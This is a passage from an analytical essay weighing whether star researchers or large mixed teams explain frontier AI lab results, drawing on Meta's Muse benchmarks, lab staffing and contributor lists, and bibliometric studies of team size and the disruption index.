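Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one score called the Intelligence Index. The scores below come from the company's *Muse Spark* (2026) and its later reports *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3*, except for the October scores, which come from Chen (2026), *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*.

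| Release in 2026 | Meta | Best Anthropic model | Best OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark: 52 | Claude Opus 4.6: ahead of Meta | GPT-5.4: 57 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2: 54 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3: 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5: ahead of Meta | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full: 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 |

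Scores are comparable only within a row, because Artificial Analysis revises the index. Muse Spark scored 52 in April but 43 on the index version in use by July. The September row shows the model Meta released. A stronger setting that only Meta's partners could use scored 62.

Meta was five points behind the leaders in April. The gap grew to nine points by July because Anthropic and OpenAI had released better models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 57 in April, but by August Meta was ahead of Google and tied with SpaceXAI for third place among American labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta drew level with OpenAI in September, and in October it moved ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and came within two points of Anthropic's best model. Meta did not have the highest score at any of these releases.

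Muse Spark and its first successor were also close to the leaders on other tests, but not in front. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 93% for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 came sixth on Text Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the top five were all Claude models, and Muse Spark 1.1 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

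Meta also became competitive on cost. In November its small model Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Intelligence Index at $0.14 per task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). It answered only 21% of one set of factual questions correctly, less than similar models, largely because it gave no answer to 64% of them.

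Meta went from a disappointing model to one near the top in about a year and a half. Most of that progress came after it formed the new lab, but it changed several other things at the same time.

### Did the stars make the difference?

The timing suggests that the new researchers helped. Bosworth says Meta lacked reasoning and mixture of experts, and Meta hired people from labs that had already mastered such methods. But it may have been paying mainly for know-how that the new researchers' less famous former colleagues also had. Know-how from 2025 explains a fast start better than it explains the results of September and October 2026. By then rivals had had more than a year to move on, so Meta needed people who could make new progress themselves.

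Compute is an obvious rival explanation. Meta was already spending heavily when Llama 4 disappointed, so compute alone was not enough. But Kan and colleagues call what followed "the most aggressive compute ramp we've ever seen". Zuckerberg said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that Meta had to decide on spending $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the new models (Cheeky Pint, 2026, in *Muse Wonder*). Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang that the financial consequences would be very bad if the model didn't work.

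Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offers limited evidence of what scale contributed. It compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released six weeks earlier. Both models did better on unfamiliar tasks as their scores on training tasks rose, but Muse Wonder Full did better than that pattern predicted. Meta attributes the difference to a larger and stronger base model, trained in its new Prometheus data centre, which draws about a gigawatt of power. Much the same people presumably built both models, so a change in staff probably doesn't explain the improvement. They may still have found better ways to train the larger model, and Meta doesn't separate the effect of size from that of better methods.

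New leadership may have mattered as much as new researchers. Bosworth says AI went from being one of Meta's many bets to the foundation of the whole company. Zuckerberg began meeting researchers himself and removing obstacles for them, which would help almost any team, elite or not. Wang, Meta's most expensive acquisition, was known for building a company, not for research. The amount Meta paid in the Scale AI deal is therefore partly evidence of how much it valued someone in a coordination role, though the money also bought a share in a business.

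Wang's account of the Muse agent also suggests that coordination was important. Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview with the podcaster David Senra, puts the team at fewer than 200 people but also states that more than 200 researchers report directly to Wang. Meeting each of 200 people for an hour a month would take him more than full-time hours. Researchers must be organising much of the work among themselves, or there are informal leaders who don't appear in the reporting structure. These figures may not cover the same group as TBD Lab's 50 members. If they do, the lab has grown to at least twice the size Zuckerberg wanted in 2025 and is now about as large as the Gemini pre-training team.

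Wang compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds are worth more than everything else, and contrasts it with building a skyscraper, where progress is steady. This is the model in which only the best idea counts. But most of his team's time on Muse went on work that looks far more like building the skyscraper. They built a prototype in a week or two, then spent seven months making it reliable. They listed more than 100 things it should be able to do, then tested and trained it on each one.

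Better data is another candidate, and Bosworth names it alongside compute and researchers as a necessary ingredient. Scale AI's business was preparing data for AI companies, and Meta also took some of the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Labs. Meta's apparent hunt for star researchers was therefore partly a purchase of execution skill. According to *Life After Llama*, more than 1,000 doctors helped prepare health training data for Muse Spark. Counts that put the lab at 50 people don't include them. But Scale AI had also worked with other leading labs, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, so its data services alone probably didn't give Meta an advantage over them.

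The small core also never worked alone. Zuckerberg's founding memo (*Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*) put Meta's existing model-building, product and FAIR teams in the same organisation as the new lab. Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 Wang was overseeing thousands of engineers, scientists and product staff. If that means at least 2,000 people, TBD Lab's 50 members were at most 2.5% of them. Meta's launch announcement credits Muse Wonder to "teams across Meta". This is plausible, even though companies have reasons to share credit generously in such announcements, because 50 researchers could hardly have built a gigawatt data centre, collected the data and put an agent on millions of phones.

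The October 2025 job cuts are the closest thing to a test of how much staff outside the core mattered. Meta cut about 600 of them, left the core alone and released a competitive model less than six months later. The lab could apparently manage without those 600 people, but thousands of others remained. Seven months after the cuts, Meta assigned 7,000 more employees to AI work, too late to help with the first Muse Spark. Meta hasn't said how many of them worked on the stronger models that followed.

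## How other labs were staffed, and what they produced

Some labs have published lists of everyone they credit with a model, often describing each person's job. These lists are the closest thing outsiders have to a staffing record, and they cover labs that hired in very different ways.

### What the contributor lists record

| Model | Names listed | How the list divides them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | About 280 | By job, from pre-training to deployment |
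| Gemini 1.0 (Google, 2023) | Over 900 | Leads, core contributors, other contributors, programme leads |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Over 500 | About 200 core contributors, then the rest |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 200 | Research and engineering, data annotation, business and compliance |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 200 | 18 core contributors, then the rest |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the most detail about jobs. It lists fewer than 20 core contributors to pre-training, and more than half of them led infrastructure work, including Greg Brockman, the infrastructure lead. One was responsible for throughput (how fast the cluster gets through data), another for uptime and stability, and others for catching errors in the software and hardware. A separate team did "training run babysitting". So most of the people OpenAI considered central to pre-training were doing engineering, in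 leading roles rather than as support staff.

OpenAI had about 375 employees in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. GPT-4's contributor list has about three-quarters as many names. GPT-4 probably needed most of the company, and OpenAI was probably also generous with credit.

Meta's paper on Llama 3 is clearer about who counts as a contributor. Core contributors worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project and the others for at least a fifth. The paper also reports that during 54 days of pre-training on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the stoppages. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because their software handled the rest. The run depended on good infrastructure engineers, but they had done much of their work before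 it began.

Reasoning models seem to have had smaller core teams. OpenAI's 2024 credits for o1 list about 20 people under "foundational contributions", including Shengjia Zhao, later chief scientist of Meta's lab, and many more in other categories. DeepSeek's R1, which uses a similar approach, had 18 core contributors. About 20 people can apparently develop a major new method if the organisation around them supplies a strong base model, chips and tools.

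Author lists don't distinguish someone who invented a method from someone who fixed a few bugs, and most leave out the contract workers who write and rate training examples. DeepSeek-V3's list is unusual in naming data annotators. The totals aren't comparable either, since each lab decides how much work earns a mention. Google's 2025 paper on Gemini 2.5 has about 3,300 authors, over three times as many as the first Gemini paper, but part of that increase may come from crediting smaller contributions. The order of names in the 2.5 paper doesn't show who contributed most, because the first dozen authors are arranged so that their initials spell "Gemini models".

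The lists still rule out the most literal version of the elite view, in which a few dozen researchers build a frontier model by themselves, but not a weaker version, in which those few dozen determine how good the model is and a lab could easily replace everyone else.

### DeepSeek hired for ability, not fame

DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the team behind the company's V2 model was mostly new graduates from leading universities, doctoral interns and people a few years out of university. He said it included no mysterious geniuses and nobody who had returned from overseas. Liang accepted that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could develop such people itself. He had earlier said that experience is useful for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity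 and enthusiasm matter more in the long run.

Liang's best example is multi-head latent attention, a design that greatly reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. He said it began as one young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent several months making it work. The researcher had no great reputation, but the idea still needed a team, and the company had to recognise that it was worth months of their time.

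In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston looked up the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers. They identified a "key team" of 31 who averaged more than 1,500 citations, and concluded that inexperienced talent did not explain DeepSeek's success. Only 24% of the contributors had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

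A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, by the same two researchers, adds two more papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model from April 2026:

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Key team | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, key team | About 700 | 1,200 |
| Careers spent entirely at Chinese institutions | 55.2% | 53.5% |

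The key team's median citation count in 2025 was less than half its average, so a few highly cited members had pulled the average up. Citation counts are also weaker evidence about hiring than they seem, because thousands of researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers once its models became famous, and those citations count toward every author's total. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that this explains part of the rise. To know whether Liang hired established researchers, we would need each person's citation count from the day they joined.

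The data complicate Liang's story about local talent. Only ten of the 31 key team members have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and the other 21 have either some affiliation abroad or no known record. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations.

DeepSeek is therefore a poor example of a lab that does without exceptional people. It recruits from highly selective universities and then selects again, much as a company would if it wanted high talent density without paying for famous names, and its example is a good argument against paying for them. With hundreds of listed authors, DeepSeek is also larger than the popular story of a tiny team suggests, though the V3 list includes annotators and compliance staff as well as researchers.

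DeepSeek also had less compute than its American rivals. Its final run for V3 used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier experiments. R1 came out in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the full version of o1, and roughly matched o1 on many tests. But DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had kept its method secret but had shown that such a method could work. Knowing this must have saved DeepSeek many failed experiments.

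### OpenAI and Anthropic both grew quickly

The two American start-ups that reached the frontier first were small when they did so, and neither stayed small:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| End of 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| Late 2024 | Over 1,500 | 900 to 950 |
| 2026 | About 4,500 (March) | 5,300 (September) |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha, and OpenAI's figure for late 2024 comes from CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 people in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. The new staff were to work mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales.

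Much of this growth has little to do with making better models. OpenAI's research organisation had only about 500 people in 2025, and the company also needs staff to sell and support a product used worldwide. A lab can therefore grow tenfold while its research staff grows much more slowly.

In 2024 OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; its chief technology officer, Mira Murati; its head of research, Bob McGrew; and John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of its post-training. It promoted Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and its models were still at or near the top of the rankings two years later. A large lab can evidently survive losing some of its top researchers. But those researchers left behind their methods, their code and the colleagues they had trained, and Pachocki had already led the work on GPT-4. OpenAI replaced exceptional people with other exceptional people, so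 its experience is little evidence of how a lab without such reserves would fare.

Anthropic offers the best evidence that a small group of stars can build a frontier lab. Its seven founders left OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, and started the company in 2021. In January 2023, two months before it released its first Claude model, Anthropic had only about 85 employees. The seven founders still control it, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's filing for a stock market listing.

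Since then Anthropic has grown to 5,300 people, over 60 times its earlier size, although Amodei said he would rather have 100 excellent people than 1,000 mixed ones. Anthropic may still choose people carefully, but a source told Axios in 2026 that he was worried about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. The shared purpose he valued seems hard to preserve at this size and with this much money on offer.

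Anthropic's compute has grown even faster than its staff. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports computing commitments of $637 billion over several years, or about $120 million per employee. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million, almost as high as the chipmaker Nvidia's. Revenue per employee is a poor measure of talent density, because revenue depends on chips as much as on people, and a company can raise it by renting more computers.

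### Google DeepMind, from AlphaFold to Gemini

Before the 2023 merger with Google Brain, DeepMind's most celebrated result came from a fairly small mixed team. The 2021 *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 2 has 34 authors, 19 of whom share first authorship. According to its contribution statement, about a dozen people developed the neural network and its training, about as many built the systems for data, analysis and running the model, and a few, including programme management staff, ran the project. Martin Steinegger, a biologist outside the company, created one of the protein sequence databases that the system relied on. John Jumper, who led the research with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had a background in physics and theoretical chemistry.

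AlphaFold 2 was a success for specialists and engineers working closely together, with Jumper as the undoubted star. It took 34 people, while the first Gemini model, which had to handle text, images, sound and code for Google's products, had over 900 credited contributors. AlphaFold 2 was a much smaller job than Gemini. It had one well-defined task, there was already a public competition to measure success, and training took under two weeks on 128 processor cores.

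The Gemini paper credits people from Google's search, cloud and assistant teams as well as the merged lab's own staff. Google doesn't publish the lab's headcount. The Gemini 2.5 paper lists 3,300 authors, which gives a rough idea of how many people contribute to the models, although many of them work elsewhere in Google.

### xAI lost all its founders

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, most of them from leading labs. They included Jimmy Ba, who had helped invent the most widely used method for updating a model's parameters, and Kyle Kosic, who had been responsible for uptime and stability on GPT-4. The company also acquired compute quickly, building a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked it first.

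That month Musk abolished the title of researcher. He called the distinction between researchers and engineers a "thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system", according to NDTV's *There Are Only Engineers*. Other labs already used shared titles, but Musk chose the title of the less prestigious group. xAI still had to divide the work. In June 2026 its human data team had hundreds of experts who trained Grok in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

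By February 2026 half of xAI's founding team had left, and the company had lost at least six other researchers within a few weeks, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Musk then reorganised the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a software business run by AI agents (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). In March he said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). By the end of that month all 11 of his co-founders had reportedly left, including Manuel Kroiss, who ran pre-training (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026).

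SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion. In August 2026 the lab, now SpaceXAI, was tied with Meta for third place among American labs, down from first. The exits might explain the decline, or rivals might have improved faster. The founders might also have left because they saw the lab falling behind.

A shortage of chips is a less likely explanation. According to Fried, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX as much as $3.1 billion a month for computing, and up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX apparently thinks it will earn more by renting those chips to a rival than by giving them to its own lab. It may lack customers for Grok, but if compute were all a lab needed, SpaceX would have good reason to keep the chips.

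### Three start-ups with little to show yet

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It had about 20 employees in early 2025 and had raised $3 billion by that April. The founders said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders have had no model to test. Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over. The company is the purest example of a small elite lab, so it would be the most interesting one to measure.

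Murati's Thinking Machines Lab started in February 2025 with about 30 people, many of them from OpenAI, and raised $2 billion within five months. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open models without running a cluster. Tinker is useful infrastructure, but it doesn't show whether the team can train a frontier model of its own.

The company has also had trouble keeping its founders. Lilian Weng was the fourth to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She reportedly returned to OpenAI. A researcher who starts a company also has to recruit, raise money and manage people. Large labs employ other people to do much of that work, which may be one reason star researchers go back to them.

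Discovery Loop is the newest of the three. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had co-led Gemini, founded it in August 2026 with two Google colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le (Stanciuc, 2026: *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). It aims to build AI that does research in machine learning, science and engineering. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that it has raised $1.2 billion and employs 43 people, chosen from thousands of applicants after more than 400 interviews. They include three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing. Dean also wants people who "collaborate rather than compete", much as Anthropic looks for people with low egos.

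Discovery Loop's team of stars began with engineering, and within days of the launch it was building its own version control, file storage, cluster scheduling and coding tools. Dean and Ghemawat are famous for this kind of work, having designed many of the systems that let Google spread a task over thousands of machines. By December Discovery Loop had run over 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents try to improve the lab's models and infrastructure. It had shown early results to a few companies but had not released a model.

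Dean says the team is at least ten times as productive per person as what its members have seen elsewhere, based on "various metrics" that he doesn't name. A large difference is plausible, because a three-month-old company has no users to support or old code to maintain, and 43 people form only 903 pairs who might need to coordinate. But an ordinary team that was equally new and small would have the same advantages. Lines of code or experiments per person are poor measures of progress. Dean was also writing to announce a funding round and attract applicants.

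A small team doesn't automatically have more chips per researcher than a large one, though small labs often say they offer more compute per person. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is about $28 million per employee, while Anthropic's computing commitments alone are $120 million per employee. Much of Anthropic's compute will serve customers, so the gap in research compute is smaller.

Investors have a reason to fund such companies that doesn't depend on what the companies produce. Likomanova writes in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that some investors now treat elite researchers as an asset in themselves, because a big technology company will probably want to buy the team if the start-up fails. Likomanova works for Radical Ventures, which later co-led Discovery Loop's funding round. The billions invested therefore show that elite researchers are scarce and that rivals will pay for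 them, but are weak evidence that a lab made up mainly of such researchers works better than a mixed one.

### The same people keep moving between labs

Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who had left to found the start-up Character.AI. He then co-led Gemini with Dean and Vinyals. In 2026 he went to OpenAI, and Jumper went to Anthropic at about the same time, according to Axios. Google lost all three of Gemini's technical leads within months. Their importance can't be judged from the models Google released soon afterwards, because they had helped to shape those models.

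Axios points out that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, and that labs pay repeatedly for the same small group. Money is only one reason researchers leave. They also want compute, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own approach, and a lab with many stars can't give all of them the final say.

DeepSeek looks much more stable. Its key team, defined as the people who appear on every one of its main papers, had 31 members after five papers and still had 31 after seven. If the Hoover Institution used the same definition both times, nobody dropped out of the group. Some members may have left the company, though, because DeepSeek sometimes credits former employees. By contrast, xAI kept none of its 11 co-founders for three years. Less famous researchers probably get fewer job offers, which gives a team of strong but little-known people an advantage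 unrelated to ability.

### Why these labs can't settle the question

| Lab | Core team | Total staff | Compute | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 500 in research (2025) | About 4,500 (March 2026) | Among the largest | At or near the top through 2026 |
| Anthropic | Just over 40 in training (2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) | $637 billion in commitments | At or near the top through 2026 |
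| Google DeepMind | 150 to 200 in pre-training | Not published | Among the largest | Level with OpenAI in April 2026, behind Meta by August |
| DeepSeek | 31 on all seven papers | 356 authors over seven papers | 2,048 chips for V3's final run | Roughly matched o1 in January 2025 |
| xAI | 11 co-founders, all gone | Not published; hundreds in data alone | 100,000 chips in 2024, more since | First in July 2025, joint third in the US in August 2026 |
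| Safe Superintelligence | 3 founders, 1 gone | About 20 (early 2025) | Not published | No known model |
| Thinking Machines | Founders, at least 4 gone | About 30 at launch | Not published | Tinker, a service for adapting models |
| Discovery Loop | 4 founders | 43 (December 2026) | Not published | No released model |

The labs with the best models employ thousands of people, and the smallest labs have released no frontier model. But the large labs also have far more compute, and most are older. Ranking the eight labs by compute, age or headcount would give a similar order each time, so the table can't show which of these matters or whether mixed teams produce better models. Anthropic looked like one of the small labs in 2022, and nobody could have predicted from its results at the time what it would become.

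People also write more about labs that succeed. Character.AI, Inflection AI and Adept all had celebrated founders, including inventors of the Transformer and a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2024 Google, Microsoft and Amazon hired away their leaders, and the three labs stopped competing to build frontier models. A list that included them would make star-led labs look worse, but it would also need to include failed labs with mixed teams. Those are harder to find because a lab without famous founders rarely gets enough money or attention for anyone to notice when it fails.

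The labs are also not independent of one another. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all began with people who had learned to train large models at OpenAI, and xAI and Discovery Loop drew people from Google. When one of these start-ups does well, part of the credit belongs to the large organisation that trained its founders and gave them engineers, data and chips to work with.

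## What publication records show about research teams

Too few frontier labs exist to compare them statistically, but databases of papers and patents cover millions of research teams. They record who worked together, what the same people did in other teams and how often later authors cited the results. Researchers can use them to compare one person's work across many teams, which nobody can do for the people behind GPT-4 or Gemini. But nearly all studies of these records measure success by citations, which matter little to a frontier lab.

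### Does impact follow the best member or the weakest?

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied 24 million articles and 3.9 million US patents in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019). They gave each person an index, roughly the citations that person's work would get without co-authors. They then predicted the impact of joint work as

β × ((a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ)/n)^(1/ρ)

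where the a's are the authors' indices, n is their number, β is the advantage of a team that size over a single author, and ρ sets who counts most. Suppose two authors have indices of 40 and 10. Leaving out β, the prediction depends on ρ as follows:

| ρ | Kind of average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Very large and positive | Only the stronger author counts | 40 |
| 1 | Ordinary average | 25 |
| Close to 0 | Geometric average | 20 |
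| −1 | Harmonic average | 16 |
| Very large and negative | Only the weaker author counts | 10 |

Teams did considerably better than people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the members became more unequal. The best fit was typically near the harmonic average, so the weaker author counted for more. In the example, doubling the stronger author's index raises the prediction from 16 to 17.8, while doubling the weaker author's raises it to 26.7.

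Under this rule, a single star raises the prediction for a larger team very little. In a team of ten people who each have an index of 10, replacing one with someone who has 40 raises the prediction by only 8%, from 10 to 10.8. In a team of ten people with 40, replacing one with someone who has 10 lowers it by 23%.

This finding counts against hiring a few stars and neglecting everyone else, but it doesn't favour mixing people of unequal ability. Two authors with an impact of 40 and two with an impact of 10 produce a total of 50 if each works with their equal, but only 32 in two mixed pairs. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that people tend to team up with others of similar impact, as Kremer's O-ring model predicts.

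The main weakness is that authors choose both their colleagues and their projects. A professor may save the best idea for a paper with another professor and give a student something safer. The student's low index would then predict few citations even if the student did excellent work. Fame probably biases the results in the opposite direction, since a well-known author attracts readers whatever the paper is like, so reputation alone doesn't explain the weak-link pattern. The formula also distinguishes authors only by their index, so it can't separate a weak researcher who chose the experiment from one who cleaned the data.

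*Two sides of the same coin*, a study of patents, finds that inventions by teams with star inventors tend to have more impact but less novelty, after adjusting for team size, year and industry. Stars may steer colleagues towards methods that have already worked for them, or companies may assign stars to their most important existing products. Such assignments would produce the same pattern even if stars had no effect on novelty.

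### Small teams and disruption

The best-known claim about team size comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They measured whether each of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects displaced earlier work or built on it.

The disruption index depends on what later papers cite. Suppose 200 later papers cite an article, something in its reference list, or both. Of these, 60 cite the article but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references. The article's score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite the article but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

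Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two famous physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of how systems organise themselves into a critical state, and scores 0.86 because most later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. The other reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted 70 years earlier, and scores −0.58 because later authors usually cite Bose and Einstein too. The second paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

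As teams grew from 1 to 50 members, their average disruption ranking fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited 5%. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their own work took longer to gain recognition.

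Wu and colleagues compared the same authors across teams of different sizes and found that much of the pattern remained, so differences in who works in small teams probably don't fully explain it. They concluded that science needs both small and large teams, but people who cite the paper in favour of small teams often leave this out.

The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but engineering and computer science were the consistent exceptions. The database covered only journals, but researchers in those fields, including AI, publish mostly at conferences. The evidence is therefore weakest for the field closest to a frontier lab. The software data don't make up for this, because 69% of the projects had the maximum score of 1.

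### Can the disruption index be trusted?

A longer reference list tends to lower an article's score even if its content is the same. Suppose the article above had ten more references. If 15 of the 60 later papers that cited only the article also cite at least one of the added references, and another 200 papers cite the added references but not the article, the score drops from 0.2 to (45 − 35)/400, or 0.025. Large teams usually cite more papers than small ones, so they could look less disruptive for this reason alone.

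In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) tested whether longer reference lists move disruption scores closer to zero. Between 2011 and 2015, the journal PNAS published some articles in a longer, online-only format. These averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the journal's other articles, but were very similar in team size and citations. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference. Reference lists have also grown over time. In *Nature*, the average rose from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020.

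Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles, adjusting for reference lists and citations. Teams of 25 scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of two, a negligible difference. They argue that the large effects in the 2019 paper come partly from using percentiles. Most scores are so close to zero that a trivial difference moves a paper far up the ranking. In the 2019 paper, for example, review articles averaged −0.0009, at about the 46th percentile, and the research they reviewed averaged 0.0008, at about the 77th. That difference of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, spans 31 percentiles.

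One of the original authors replied in Lin, Li and Wu (2025), *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. The critics had counted only citations from the first five years, but papers by small teams often take longer to attract citations. Lin and colleagues reproduced the positive effect of team size with a five-year window and found that it turned negative with windows of ten years or more. They saw the same reversal when they scored a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 over five years and then over twenty. This answers the critics well on the direction of the effect but doesn't show that the effect is large.

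Data errors can also inflate disruption scores, because a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score if anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. They were criticising a different claim, that science has become less disruptive over time, and said the decline disappeared when they excluded papers with no recorded references.

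Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), who made that claim, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they leave out such papers. They also found that their critics' data included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Neither side was arguing about team size, but poor data could make people who work alone look more disruptive than they are, because editorials and comments typically have short reference lists, as do many single-author items.

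Huang and Xie renewed the dispute over team size in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an analysis of 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors, and larger teams then scored higher on disruption. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding people causes disruption, since large teams may also have more money or choose different topics.

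Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) objected in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index makes almost everything look disruptive. A paper can score below zero against a reference only if more than half the papers that cite it also cite that reference. This is impossible if the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the paper, so a famous paper gets a positive score against every obscure paper it cites. The Bose–Einstein paper scores −0.59 against the breakthrough it extended, but 0.96 against a little-known paper on optical traps. Its average score is 0.61, which would make it highly disruptive. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive ones on the new index.

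Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were more likely than single authors to be among the 5% with the lowest disruption scores. So teams more often produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. But this doesn't show that they produce disruptive work less often, because large teams could be overrepresented at both extremes, as Nobel-winning papers are.

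Neither index performed well in an independent test. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested how well eight indices could pick out honoured papers among 10.7 million. The table shows how often a randomly chosen honoured paper scored higher than a randomly chosen other paper. Guessing would give 50%.

| Honoured papers | Original index | New index | Number of citations |
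|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 63% | 73% | 83% |
| Nobel Prize | 53% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 31% | 90% | 97% |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 25% | 91% | 99% |

Counting citations worked best every time, and adding the new index barely improved the results. The new index also rated review articles as more disruptive than original research, which makes little sense. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prizes are an imperfect standard because committees also honour work that develops earlier ideas. The original index's results depend heavily on the data. Its figure for Nobel papers was 53% here, 73% in Huang and Xie's test and 78% in Lin, Yang and Wu's.

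*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody should use any version of the index to decide the composition of a workforce. That seems right for a lab choosing its team size, because even the direction of the effect depends on the version of the index and how long one waits to measure it, and the raw differences are tiny.

### Leaders and supporters within a team

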